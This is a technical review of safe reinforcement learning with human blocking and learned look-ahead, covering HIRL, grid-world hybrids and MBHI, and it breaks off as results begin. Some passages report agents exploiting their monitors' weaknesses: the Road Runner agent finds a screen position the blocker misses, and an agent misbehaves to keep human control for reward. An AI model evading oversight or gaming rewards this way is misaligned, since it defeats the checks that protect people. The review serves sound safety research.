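# Safe reinforcement learning with human blocking and learned look-ahead

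## Catastrophes, look-ahead and overriding an action: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment (for a car, its position, its speed and whatever lies ahead), carries out an action, and receives a number, the reward, which is high when things go well. The environment then moves to a new state, by rules that the agent does not know at the start. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over time, usually counting later rewards somewhat less. Safe reinforcement learning studies how to do this without accidents. One family of methods checks each action before the agent carries it out. A learned model predicts what would follow, and if the predicted outcome is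 bad, another controller or a person takes over.

### Why trial and error is not enough

In this field, a catastrophe is an outcome that the overseer or designer considers unacceptable even once. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) applies the word to actions that a human overseer finds "unacceptable under any circumstances", even in the first minute of training. For a car learning to drive, hitting a pedestrian would be a catastrophe, while driving too slowly would only be poor performance.

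Plain reinforcement learning cannot meet that standard. An agent with no model of its environment learns that an action is bad by taking it or a similar one and receiving a low reward. A larger penalty discourages the agent more strongly from repeating the action, but doesn't prevent the first mistake. The agent could train in a simulator first, but Saunders and colleagues point out that for many tasks nobody can simulate people accurately, and that safety matters most in tasks that involve people. The agent could also start by imitating a human, but any difference between its behavior and the human's can be dangerous, and further trial and error can bring the bad behavior back.

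Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning sets a weaker target. The designer attaches a cost to each undesirable event, and the agent must keep the average total cost of an episode (one run of the task) below a limit d:

E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

Here c(sₜ, aₜ) is the cost of taking action aₜ in state sₜ at step t, γ is a factor just below 1 that shrinks later costs, and E is the average over runs. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that a limit on average cost suits wear or battery drain, where some is acceptable, but not collisions. They give 25 as the limit in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. If each step in contact with an obstacle costs 1 and later costs are not discounted, an agent that touches nothing in half its episodes and is in contact for 50 steps in each of the others meets this limit exactly. More generally, *Safe Score Matching* (2026)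 states that even the best policy under an average limit can break the safety condition on individual runs.

The stricter alternative bans certain states outright, so the condition must hold at every step of every run. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot holding a glass, which may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface, however carefully the robot behaved earlier in the run. The chance constraint falls between the average limit and the outright ban. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) defines it as a probability of at least 1 − δ that the whole run stays safe, so a δ of 0.01 allows up to one run in a hundred, on average, to end in catastrophe.

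It also matters when the ban starts to apply. Zhao and colleagues distinguish methods that become safe only after training from methods that keep every intermediate policy safe. Wagner and colleagues aim for zero cost but disregard accidents during training, because they assume training happens in simulation or another controlled environment. If a robot learns on a factory floor, accidents during training count as much as later ones.

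### A car and a pedestrian

Banning the unsafe states is not enough, because a catastrophe can become unavoidable before it happens. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) illustrates this with two cars approaching a pedestrian. One is so close and so fast that it will hit the pedestrian even if it brakes at once, while the other still has room to stop. The first car is in an irrecoverable state, meaning one that is not yet a catastrophe but from which every course of action leads to one. A check only for whether a car was touching someone would pass both cars. The engineer can usually list the unsafe states, but which states are irrecoverable depends on how the car moves, so the system has to identify them by prediction.

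How far ahead the system must predict depends on the car's speed. Chalkdust's *Stopping distances in the Highway Code are wrong* quotes the UK Highway Code as allowing 9 metres for thinking and 14 for braking at 30 mph, and 21 for thinking and 75 for braking at 70 mph. The article argues that these figures are too low. Braking distance grows with the square of speed. If the car slows at a constant rate, braking over these distances takes about 2.1 seconds from 30 mph and about 4.8 seconds from 70 mph.

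The look-ahead horizon, the number of future steps that a safety check examines, has to cover that braking time. A car at 30 mph that starts braking as hard as it can 13.9 metres from a pedestrian will hit the pedestrian at low speed, but not for nearly two seconds. A forecast that stops after one second shows a car that is slowing down and has not hit anyone. With ten decisions a second, the check needs about 21 steps at 30 mph and 48 at 70. Thomas and colleagues make this requirement explicit by assuming that every irrecoverable state ends in a violation within some fixed number of steps, whatever the agent does. A planner that has a perfect model and looks that far ahead can then avoid irrecoverable states as well as unsafe ones.

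The look-ahead must cover at least the time needed to brake. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds time for sensing and for switching between controllers. If the fallback is a human, the look-ahead must also cover that person's reaction time. The Highway Code assumes that a driver reacts in 0.67 seconds, but the research body TRL put the average at 1.5 seconds when the road-safety charity Brake asked it for evidence.

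A locally avoidable catastrophe is one that the agent can still avert by changing the last action before it. Saunders and colleagues give an example from the video game Pong, in which a paddle drifting towards a forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen can move up just before it gets there. A non-local catastrophe needs a correction several steps earlier. Losing a point in Pong is often non-local, since the decisive mistake may have happened hundreds of frames earlier. A difference in acceleration can be enough to determine which kind a catastrophe is. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) built two versions of a task in which the agent must reach a target without touching a barrier. The versions differ in acceleration, and the catastrophe is locally avoidable in only one of them. Similarly, a car moving at a crawl can stop at the last moment, while the same car at 30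 mph has to brake earlier.

### The parts of an override

A system that overrides actions on the strength of a forecast has four parts:

- a judgment of what is dangerous, which can come from a rule that an engineer writes or from a blocker, meaning a person who stops actions judged to lead to catastrophe, or a classifier trained to imitate that person;
- a forecast of where the agent's action will lead;
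- a threshold for stepping in, say a predicted catastrophe probability of 10 percent;
- a fallback policy, the controller that acts when the system rejects the agent's own action (papers also call it a backup, recovery or safe policy).

MBHI, the system of Xu and colleagues, illustrates all four. A classifier trained on human decisions scores each step of a short forecast, and if the highest score passes the threshold, a planner replaces the action.

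In control engineering, a safety filter combines a monitor with a fallback policy and can protect any task policy. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides the filter into a monitor, a fallback and an intervention mechanism, and places both the judgment and the forecast in the monitor. According to a theorem in *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the filter works with any fallback policy, even a poor one, as long as the monitor accurately predicts whether that fallback will keep the system safe. A car whose fallback brakes half as hard needs 28 metres to stop instead of 14, so the monitor must intervene sooner and the car loses time.

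A shield is a component that overrides the agent's actions whenever they would violate a stated safety condition. Wagner and colleagues note that shields typically need an accurate model of the environment and can require a lot of computation.

A safety critic is a learned function that takes a state and an action and estimates the risk of a future catastrophe, without forecasting each step. In one scheme that Zhao and colleagues describe, the agent keeps drawing new actions from its policy until the critic's estimate for one falls below a limit.

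### Forecasting with a learned model

The forecast comes from a world model, which is trained by ordinary supervised learning to predict the next state, or a compressed description of it, from the current state and action. Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning*, recorded simulated robots taking random actions and trained a neural network to predict the change from each state to the next. When the input is a camera image, the model can first compress the image into a short list of numbers and then predict how that list will change, as in *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026). Running a policy inside the model instead of in the real environment produces an imagined rollout, a sequence of predicted future states.

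World models improve sample efficiency, so an agent needs less real interaction to reach a given level of performance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that matched a strong model-free method on a simulated running robot with an eighth of the data. A good model might also make an agent safer by letting it recognize a catastrophic action without ever having tried it. Saunders and colleagues compare this to the way chemists avoid dangerous substances to which nobody has ever been exposed.

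The difficulty is that each prediction becomes the input to the next. Suppose that a single prediction is off by at most ε, and that each further step multiplies an existing error by at most L. After H steps the error can reach

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) = ε(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1).

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this growth. With ε at 1 centimetre and L at 1.2, the worst-case error is 26 centimetres after 10 steps and 2.25 metres after the 21 steps the car needs at 30 mph. The horizon therefore has to be long enough to show the accident and short enough for the forecast to be useful, but no length is guaranteed to satisfy both. Cautious horizons and uncertainty estimates help, but *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that no remedy so far removes the problem.

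A model with low average error can still be unsafe. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot approaching an obstacle hidden from view. If the model's internal state loses the obstacle's location, the model may predict a clear path, and the planner may choose it.

The usual precaution is to train an ensemble of several models separately for the same prediction and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Chua and colleagues used five networks, each trained on its own random resample of the recorded data. The networks agree where data are plentiful and disagree far from the data. Their disagreement is useful here because an agent that avoids catastrophes collects little data near them, where the forecast matters most. Agreement is weaker evidence, since networks trained on the same records can all make the same mistake.

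### One decision by model predictive control

The world model can also supply the fallback policy. Model predictive control (MPC) means choosing an action by searching over sequences of future actions in a model, carrying out the first one, and searching again at the next step. Suppose that the car is doing 30 mph, 16 metres from the pedestrian, and that the controller sets the pedals ten times a second to a value between −1 (full brake) and 1 (full throttle). In the simplest version, which Nagabandi and colleagues used, one decision goes like this:

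1. Draw a large number of random sequences, each of 21 pedal settings.
2. For each sequence, start the world model from the car's present state and feed in the settings one by one, which gives 21 predicted states.
3. Add up the predicted rewards along each sequence. In this case, count a little for every metre travelled and subtract a huge penalty for touching the pedestrian.
4. Pick the sequence with the highest total and carry out only its first setting.
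5. Observe where the car really is, drop the rest of the plan and start again.

The planner discards 20 of the 21 planned settings and starts each new search from a real observation, so the model's errors accumulate within a plan but don't carry over to the next.

Random sequences work badly when plans are long. To stop within 16 metres, the car must brake almost fully at nearly every step. If the settings are drawn evenly from the range, the chance that all 21 land in the hardest-braking quarter is about one in four trillion. Chua and colleagues therefore used the cross-entropy method, which searches in rounds and draws new sequences close to the best ones from the previous round. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) reports a typical set-up. The first round draws 300 sequences from a bell curve centered on zero. The world model predicts the outcome of each, and the planner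 keeps the best 10. For the car, those will be sequences that brake more than most. The planner then moves the center of the curve to the average of those 10, sets its width to their spread, and draws 300 new sequences. After 15 rounds, or 4,500 imagined rollouts, the draws should cluster around hard braking, and the car carries out the first action of the best sequence.

A thorough search returns whatever scores best in the model, and sometimes the score is high only because the model is wrong, for instance when it predicts a nonexistent gap beside the pedestrian. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this model exploitation. It is a particular worry in a fallback policy, because there is no further safeguard if it fails.

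### Missed catastrophes and false alarms

A false negative is a dangerous action that the blocker or monitor lets through, and a false positive is a harmless action that it stops. If an agent attempts 1,000 catastrophes during training and the blocker catches 99 percent of them, ten still happen. To have an even chance of preventing all 1,000, the blocker would need about a 99.93 percent chance of catching each one, assuming its misses are independent. They may not be, because an agent that earns reward by getting through a gap in the blocker's judgment will tend to go back to it.

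A false positive does less harm than a false negative, but it has many more chances to occur. If the same agent takes a million harmless actions and the blocker wrongly stops 1 percent of them, the agent is interrupted 10,000 times. With enough interruptions, it may never learn the task. Lowering the threshold produces more false positives and fewer false negatives. Saunders and colleagues recommend starting with a very low threshold, accepting the false positives, and gradually raising the threshold until the agent can learn.

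## Human blocking without look-ahead: Atari games in 2017 and grid worlds in 2019

The simplest kind of override uses no forecast. A person watches the agent and blocks any action that looks catastrophic, and a classifier trained on those decisions later takes the person's place. Saunders and colleagues built such a system in 2017 and called it human intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL). It worked well enough for others to build on, and they added learned models largely because of the problems it ran into.

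### From a table of bad actions to a trained blocker

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), a forerunner that shares two of HIRL's four authors, describes an agent on a grid with pits of lava. When the agent tries to step into a pit, a human overseer leaves it where it is and gives it a reward of −200 or lower. The program stores that combination of square and action in a table and blocks it automatically from then on. Once the agent has tried every catastrophic action, the table is complete and the overseer can leave.

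A table of stored examples helps only if the agent meets exactly the same state again, which rarely happens in a video game and never on a street. Abel and colleagues therefore suggested replacing the table with a classifier that generalizes from the examples. Their test was a ball-catching game with a speed limit, in which a hand-written rule took the place of the person. After 400,000 actions, an agent without blocking scored almost as well as a blocked one, but its total score over the whole run was about five times worse.

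HIRL put a real person in the loop. At each step the person sees the state s and the action a that the agent proposes. If the action is catastrophic, the person sends a safe action a* to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty r* in place of the reward. The system stores every pair (s, a) with a label for whether the person blocked it. The experiments ran in three phases:

1. For 4.5 hours, a person (Saunders or Sastry) watched a fresh agent play a slowed-down game and blocked its catastrophic actions.
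2. With the game paused, the researchers trained a blocker, a neural network that takes the screen image and the proposed action and gives a score for how likely the person would be to block it.
3. For the next 12 to 24 hours the agent trained at full speed with the blocker in the person's place. The person did not come back, and the blocker never switched off.

The researchers chose the blocker's threshold from the collected examples, aiming for no false negatives. Blocking stops the agent from taking a dangerous action but doesn't by itself lower the agent's estimate of that action's value, so without a penalty the agent could keep proposing it indefinitely.

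Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers defined some. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle into a zone at the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was shooting one's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it was losing a life on Level 1. All three are locally avoidable, which made it easy to replace a blocked action. In Pong, the blocker always substituted "up". In Space Invaders, it kept the agent's movement but removed the shot. In Road Runner, the agent had to choose again until the blocker allowed an action, and the blocker always allowed the one it scored as least dangerous.

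### Zero catastrophes in two games out of three

Without oversight, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With HIRL, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. Saunders and colleagues found no sign that frequent blocking slowed learning, even though it effectively changes the rules of the game for the agent. The HIRL agents improved faster than agents that received the penalties but were not blocked.

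The Pong blocker also worked on agents other than the one it was trained with. The researchers tested it on agents with different network designs, one with a different learning algorithm, and one they had first rewarded for entering the forbidden zone, and it stopped every attempt to enter. If this held in general, a person would have to label only once per task, however many agents the engineers later tried. But the blocker only had to recognize when the paddle was too low, which is a very simple visual concept, so the result may not extend to harder ones.

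Road Runner was harder. The death rate fell fiftyfold, from one per 200 frames to one per 10,000, but ten million frames of training at the lower rate would still include about a thousand deaths. If even one catastrophe is too many, HIRL failed in this game.

### How the Road Runner blocker failed

In Road Runner, the player flees from a coyote. If the player dies at the right moment, part of Level 1 repeats, and an agent that has not mastered Level 2 scores more by repeating Level 1 than by moving on. The reward therefore encouraged the deaths that the blocker was meant to prevent.

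An early version of the blocker kept deaths low at first, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. In videos, the agent now moved along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. Saunders and colleagues presume that the blocker missed these deaths because the position looks unlike the others in the game.

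This is distribution shift, in which a classifier is used in situations that differ from its training data. Any learning agent causes some shift because its behavior changes. HIRL makes the problem worse because the agent avoids the penalty and keeps the full reward wherever the blocker misses a danger. In Pong, entering the zone earned nothing, so an ordinary agent had nothing to gain from such a miss.

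The researchers went through the 20,000 frames of training data, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, and retrained the blocker. The average death rate fell twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. At least some of the deaths must therefore have come from mistakes a person made during hours of labeling, and not only from the novelty of the corner.

They also suggest bringing the person back for further rounds of labeling as the agent's behavior shifts, but someone has to notice the shift. In Road Runner, the sign was a rising number of deaths, which would come too late outside a game.

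### Why the blocker can't be switched off

Saunders and colleagues tested whether the blocker is still needed once an agent has learned from penalties to avoid catastrophes. They used agents that were penalized for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them. In Pong and Road Runner, they made the penalty larger than the total reward an agent could get in an episode, so no reward could make up for a catastrophe. The rate of catastrophes fell to a low level and stayed there, but did not reach zero.

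One possible reason is that these agents choose their actions partly at random. Another is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier once its new training data no longer contain it. ("Catastrophic" describes the extent of the loss, not an accident.) To tell the two apart, the researchers counted the catastrophes that a trained Pong agent attempted under the blocker's protection, with and without randomness and with and without further learning.

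| Choice of action | Further learning | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Partly random | On | 0.012 |
| Always the top-rated action | On | 0.079 |
| Partly random | Off | 0.003 |
| Always the top-rated action | Off | 0 |

When the researchers removed the randomness but let learning continue, the rate of attempts rose more than sixfold, which suggests that randomness was not the main cause. When they stopped only the learning, the rate fell to a quarter of its original level, and when they removed both, the attempts ceased. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and three in ten.

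Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues had described the mechanism a year earlier in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016). Once an agent avoids a danger, its recent experience contains no examples of that danger. As the network trains on this experience, its estimates for the dangerous states drift, and eventually the agent returns to them. A bigger penalty doesn't help for long, because the penalty disappears from the data along with the accident.

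Their demonstration is a game whose state is a single number, the player's position on a hill. The player moves left or right, earns more the higher it stands, and dies if it goes over the edge. The solution is to climb to some point and turn back beyond it. A standard agent learns this quickly but later fails by always moving uphill, because all its recent experience suggests that higher is better.

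Lipton and colleagues responded by training a second network to estimate danger from a permanent store of dangerous states, and they subtracted its estimate from the agent's learning target. On the hill, their agents stopped dying within 14 runs. In the Atari game Seaquest, the score went up but the catastrophe rate stayed about the same. Such a penalty still leaves the agent free to take dangerous actions, and the second network needs real accidents to learn from.

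HIRL deals with forgetting more simply. As Saunders and colleagues point out in a 2018 version of their paper, the blocker does not change after its training, so it will still stop the agent however much the agent forgets. The drawback, which showed up in Road Runner, is that a fixed blocker can't learn about a new part of the screen.

### What the human hours depend on

Saunders and colleagues give a simple formula for the time C that a person must spend watching:

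C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time the person needs per observation, ρ is the ratio of all observations to those that show an attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of example catastrophes the blocker needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. That comes to 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The factor ρ was so low because an untrained agent constantly moves the paddle down into the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames the agent had learned to stay out, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that already stayed out, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, which is about 110 days around the clock or nearly a year of eight-hour shifts. Even with t at 0.1 seconds, which the researchers treat as the human limit, it would have taken two weeks without a break.

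A more sample-efficient agent can therefore need more human time. Suppose a new Pong agent learns to avoid the zone after 60 attempts. The first 60 examples take the person about 2.2 hours. The blocker still needs 60 more, and at one example per 100,000 observations, collecting them takes another 55 days. HIRL's penalty makes this worse because it teaches the agent to stop producing the examples the blocker needs. Sample efficiency does help when catastrophes are spread across a large environment, because the agent reaches them sooner. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames just to visit every room with a ledge it could fall from. Watching that many frames would take a person at least a year.

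The usual way to shorten labeling is to make the agent attempt more catastrophes early on. In Space Invaders, after the person had blocked a few shots at the left-hand barrier, the agent stayed to the left of it and didn't go under the other two for many episodes. The researchers estimated that labeling would take 70 hours at that pace, and solved this by starting some episodes with the agent in the middle or on the right of the screen. Xu and colleagues later kept their agents from learning to avoid obstacles during labeling, and sometimes started them next to one. This reduced labeling to three to five hours per task.

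These tricks suit a simulator better than the real world, where the person might fail to block any extra attempt at a dangerous action. For this reason, a later system, ReQueST, has people judge imagined danger. HIRL also needs an environment slow enough for a person to step in, and slowing the environment down also slows the agent's learning.

### Whether the person can leave for good

In HIRL, the person does not return after the handover. As an alternative, Saunders and colleagues propose calling the person back only when the agent gets near a danger or enters unfamiliar territory. They add that whatever decides when to call must have no false negatives.

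Later theory gives some idea of when this can work. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do but never sees how close it came to disaster. They prove that, in general, an agent whose rate of questions falls towards zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always have avoided it. A system like HIRL, which stops asking after the first few hours, has no protection against that worst case.

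They also prove that an agent that asks for help in unfamiliar situations can avoid catastrophe almost as well as its mentor while asking less and less often. The result requires that the mentor's policy belong to a class simple enough to learn by standard methods. It also requires that what is safe in one situation be nearly as safe in similar ones, with the possible loss growing no faster than the distance between them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to agents that must also earn reward in environments where some errors are permanent.

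The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complex. In the 2025 paper, the bound on the agent's total shortfall after T steps grows as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. When n is 10, the exponent is about 0.95, so the bound on the average shortfall per step shrinks very slowly. For comparison, the raw image that HIRL's blocker received contains 25,200 numbers. The theory therefore supports asking for help in unfamiliar situations more than it supports any particular time for the person to stop supervising.

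Recent work on robot arms has reduced human intervention much further while keeping a person involved. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains a system that takes over when the robot stops making progress, which lowered the share of steps under human control from 34.3 to 14.6 percent. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) keeps training the intervening system as the robot improves, and regularly makes the robot work unassisted for a while to see how good it has become. Human intervention averaged 0.77 percent over five tasks.

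That approach avoids HIRL's problem of a fixed judge and a changing agent. But it mostly aims to reduce wasted effort, and a trial period without assistance is acceptable only if failure is acceptable. Lin and colleagues keep human takeover as a separate safety override. An intervention rate also leaves out the time a person spends watching. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) makes the general point that takeovers can become rarer while the total work of oversight grows, and that neither human operators nor learned triage has been shown to detect every unsafe state.

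### Adding a learned model in grid worlds

Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, tried to reduce the human time HIRL requires by giving the agent a learned model of its environment. They used two small worlds. One is a four-by-four grid with some squares on fire. The other, Island Navigation, is a slightly larger map surrounded by water. The agent sees this map as a 32-by-32-pixel image. Stepping into fire or water counts as a catastrophe.

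Their hybrid agent first moves at random for 50 episodes to collect data for training a world model that also predicts rewards. For the next 150 episodes, it uses the simplest form of model predictive control (MPC), with random action sequences. An ordinary model-free agent then starts from the successful runs and trains for another 1,000 episodes. A person blocks unsafe actions during the first 25 episodes, up to 1,000 steps, and then a blocker trained on those decisions takes over. At HIRL's 0.8 seconds per label, labeling 1,000 steps would take about 13 minutes.

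Prakash and colleagues counted the catastrophes over 1,200 episodes of training:

| Agent | 4×4 grid | Island Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 162 | 188 |
| Model-free with blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Hybrid | 49 | 100 |
| Hybrid with blocker | 7 | 22 |

In both worlds, the hybrid agent without a blocker had fewer catastrophes than the model-free agent with one. An agent that starts from successful runs spends less time on trial and error, so it has fewer chances to cause a catastrophe. The blocker was also more effective with the hybrid agent. In Island Navigation, it prevented about a sixth of the model-free agent's catastrophes and more than three quarters of the hybrid's.

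Better training data may explain part of this. With 1,000 steps of labels from the model-based phase, the blocker classified 89 percent of test examples correctly, against 78 percent with labels from a model-free agent. The researchers think the model-based phase gave a better spread of examples because it explores more randomly. But on their published schedule, the person's 25 episodes fall within the 50 episodes of random movement, before the planner starts. If they followed that schedule, random movement without a model might have produced equally good labels.

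### Perfect recall and 22 catastrophes

The Island Navigation blocker trained on 1,000 steps of model-based data had 100 percent recall on its test data, meaning it caught every dangerous action there. With a blocker trained on 1,000 steps, the hybrid agent still walked into the water 22 times, or about once every 55 episodes.

A blocker can achieve high recall by blocking nearly everything. One model-free blocker, trained on 750 steps, also reached 100 percent recall but classified only 55 percent of the examples correctly. The published figures imply that about half of the test examples were dangerous and that this blocker stopped nearly nine in ten of the harmless ones. The blocker with 89 percent accuracy stopped far fewer harmless examples, so its recall is better evidence that it could tell dangerous examples from harmless ones.

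Even then, a blocker with a perfect score on a finite test can miss dangerous actions later. If it catches all 100 dangerous actions in a test, its true miss rate could be as high as 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, an agent that keeps exploring for a thousand episodes can easily have several accidents.

The test examples also came from the same early period as the training examples, when a person was watching an agent that had just started learning. Prakash and colleagues attribute the misses to the difficulty of covering every possible state, especially states the agent has never encountered. The same weakness appeared in Road Runner, and HIRL's handover rule did not guard against it, because the person left once the blocker did well on held-out examples from the oversight phase. That test did not measure how well the blocker would imitate the person in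 the new states the agent reached later.

That explanation is less convincing for the smaller world. A grid of 16 squares with four possible moves has only 64 combinations of position and action. If the fires stay where they are, a person watching 1,000 steps could see most of them, and Abel and colleagues' lookup table would block every one the person had stopped. The seven catastrophes there suggest that the network also made ordinary mistakes on states it had seen, which more labels might have fixed. In Island Navigation, the blocker reached 100 percent accuracy and recall with 2,000 steps, but the researchers deliberately used the weaker version in their safety comparison so that differences between the agents would show.

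More labels would not help with catastrophes that are already unavoidable by the time the blocker evaluates an action. In a grid world the agent stands still between moves, so blocking the last step before a catastrophe is always enough. When Xu and colleagues ran HIRL on five tasks with moving bodies, it protected the agent in the one task where the agent could stop at once and failed in the other four. The hybrid agent of 2019 had a model that could predict several steps ahead, but used it only to find rewarding actions. Its blocker judged one proposed action at a time and did not receive the model's imagined rollouts, which could have shown a more distant accident.

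## Human blocking with an imagined future: the MBHI experiments

In 2021, Xu and colleagues presented MBHI, which gives the blocker the forecasts it lacked in the grid worlds. Before the agent acts, the program simulates the agent's policy in a learned model, and trained blockers score every step of that imagined future. If the forecast contains a catastrophe, a planner picks the action instead.

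This changes what the human labels have to contain. In HIRL, a human overseeing a vehicle that can't stop at once would have to judge by eye the last moment at which braking still helps, and the blocker would have to learn that judgment. In MBHI, it can be enough for the labels to mark the danger itself, because the forecast provides the early warning. But the agent's safety then depends on a second learned component, whose forecasts can be wrong even where the labels are right.

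### One decision, step by step

In PuckWorld-L, one of five simulated tasks in the paper, a puck has to reach a target without touching a barrier, and it speeds up and slows down only gradually. Suppose that it is heading straight for the barrier at its top speed of 0.025 units per step, with 0.16 units to go, and that the policy proposes to keep going. MBHI has four dynamics models and four blockers, and in this task it looks ten steps ahead. The decision goes like this:

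1. Each dynamics model predicts the state that the proposed action leads to. The policy chooses an action for that predicted state, the model predicts the next state, and so on for ten steps. The result is four imagined rollouts.
2. Each blocker scores every transition in every rollout, from 0 for harmless to 1 for one that a person would certainly block. That makes 160 scores.
3. For each of the ten steps, the program averages the 16 scores that belong to it.
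4. The highest of the ten averages becomes the estimate of danger.
5. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the program discards the proposed action and the planner chooses another. Otherwise the agent's action goes ahead.

If bᵢⱼₖ is the score that blocker j gives to step k of the rollout in model i, the estimate of danger is

D = maxₖ (1/16) Σᵢ Σⱼ bᵢⱼₖ.

Taking the maximum over the steps keeps nine harmless steps from diluting a fatal one. In the example, accurate models would predict that the puck reaches the barrier on the seventh step. The average for that step would jump, and the planner would start to brake. Braking one step later, with 0.135 units left, would be too late.

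The check takes fairly little computation because it follows only one policy. The planner has to search many possible futures, but it runs only when the check rejects an action.

### What the planner looks for

The planner uses model predictive control and rates each sequence of actions by its predicted reward, by its predicted danger, and by how far the predicted states lie from states already known to be unsafe. In outline, with α and β as weights,

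score = predicted reward − α × predicted danger + β × distance from known unsafe states.

The formula printed in the paper adds the danger term instead of subtracting it, which would make the planner favor dangerous actions. The plus sign is probably a misprint, because the surrounding text requires danger to count against an action. Anyone who rebuilds MBHI from the formula has to correct the sign.

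The distance term is useful where the blockers' scores are nearly flat. Two plans may both score close to 0 for danger while one passes much nearer to the barrier, and the distance term separates them. It is a rough guide, because a measure based on position alone would rank a puck at rest 0.1 units from the barrier as more dangerous than one 0.15 units away that is about to hit it at top speed.

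The planner uses gradients to improve its plans. Because the dynamics models and the blockers are neural networks, the program can calculate how a small change to each planned action would change the total score, then shift the plan in the direction that raises it. If a plan brakes too gently, the gradient points towards harder braking, so the search doesn't have to find it by chance. Xu and colleagues compared several optimizers for the planner and describe their method as efficient. Efficiency matters because the agent needs a replacement action within the same time step as the override. But following gradients can also make model exploitation worse.

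An override also affects what the agent learns, because MBHI uses a graded penalty that gives the agent some information about how bad a blocked action was. Near danger, the program masks the agent's exploration, the random variation it normally adds to its actions to try new things. The program also splits the replay buffer, the store of past experience the agent trains on. Splitting it should reduce the kind of forgetting seen in the Atari games.

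Rewards after an override need careful design. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, tried giving an agent a reward of +1 for every step under human control. The agent learned nothing useful, because it could collect the most reward by misbehaving constantly so that the person never gave back control. They also point out that nobody sees what the rejected action would have led to, because another action replaced it. Penalizing the rejected action, as HIRL and MBHI do, avoids the incentive to misbehave.

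### How much warning the puck needs

The published settings of PuckWorld-L are enough to calculate how early the warning has to come. The calculation below is not from the paper and assumes continuous motion and a head-on approach.

The puck's top speed v is 0.025 units per step, and braking takes off at most a = 0.002 per step. The stopping distance is

v²/(2a) = 0.025²/0.004 ≈ 0.156 units.

A puck moving at full speed covers this stopping distance in 6.25 steps, so the check has to look about seven steps ahead to predict the contact while the puck still has room to stop. Braking to a halt takes 12.5 steps, but the check does not need to look that far ahead if the policy it forecasts keeps the puck at full speed.

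A policy that brakes, but not hard enough, is more difficult to catch. The puck still hits the barrier, only later. If the agent starts braking at the last possible point and uses a fraction f of the full force, the time to contact is

t = (v/a)(1 − √(1 − f))/f.

| Share of full braking force | Steps until contact | Speed at contact, as a share of top speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 6.3 | 100 percent |
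| 50 percent | 7.3 | 71 percent |
| 90 percent | 9.5 | 32 percent |
| 99 percent | 11.4 | 10 percent |

Xu and colleagues used a look-ahead of ten steps, which is enough for every row of the table except the last. In that row, a ten-step forecast shows the puck slowing down without touching anything. By the time the forecast reaches the contact, even full braking can't prevent a light touch, which still counts as a catastrophe.

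In the other version of PuckWorld, where the puck can stop at once, the researchers used a one-step look-ahead. That would be too short for PuckWorld-L, where a puck that starts braking 0.025 units from the barrier, one step before contact, still hits it at 92 percent of its top speed.

A much longer look-ahead would catch even the gentlest collision, but the forecast would be less accurate. If errors grow by a factor of 1.2 per step, as in the first section's example, looking ten steps ahead instead of seven doubles the worst-case error, and looking twenty steps ahead multiplies it by about 14.

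The calculation works because the puck's physics are simple enough to write down. For a body with many joints, nobody can calculate the stopping distance from two constants, so the horizon has to be found through trial runs. On a real machine, some of those runs would use a horizon that is too short.

### Results on five simulated tasks

Xu and colleagues based each result on five training runs with different random seeds. They compared MBHI with four other methods. PPO and DDPG are standard model-free methods. STEVE uses an ensemble of learned models to improve its estimates of future reward, giving more weight to less uncertain forecasts. The fourth method is HIRL, adapted to these tasks.

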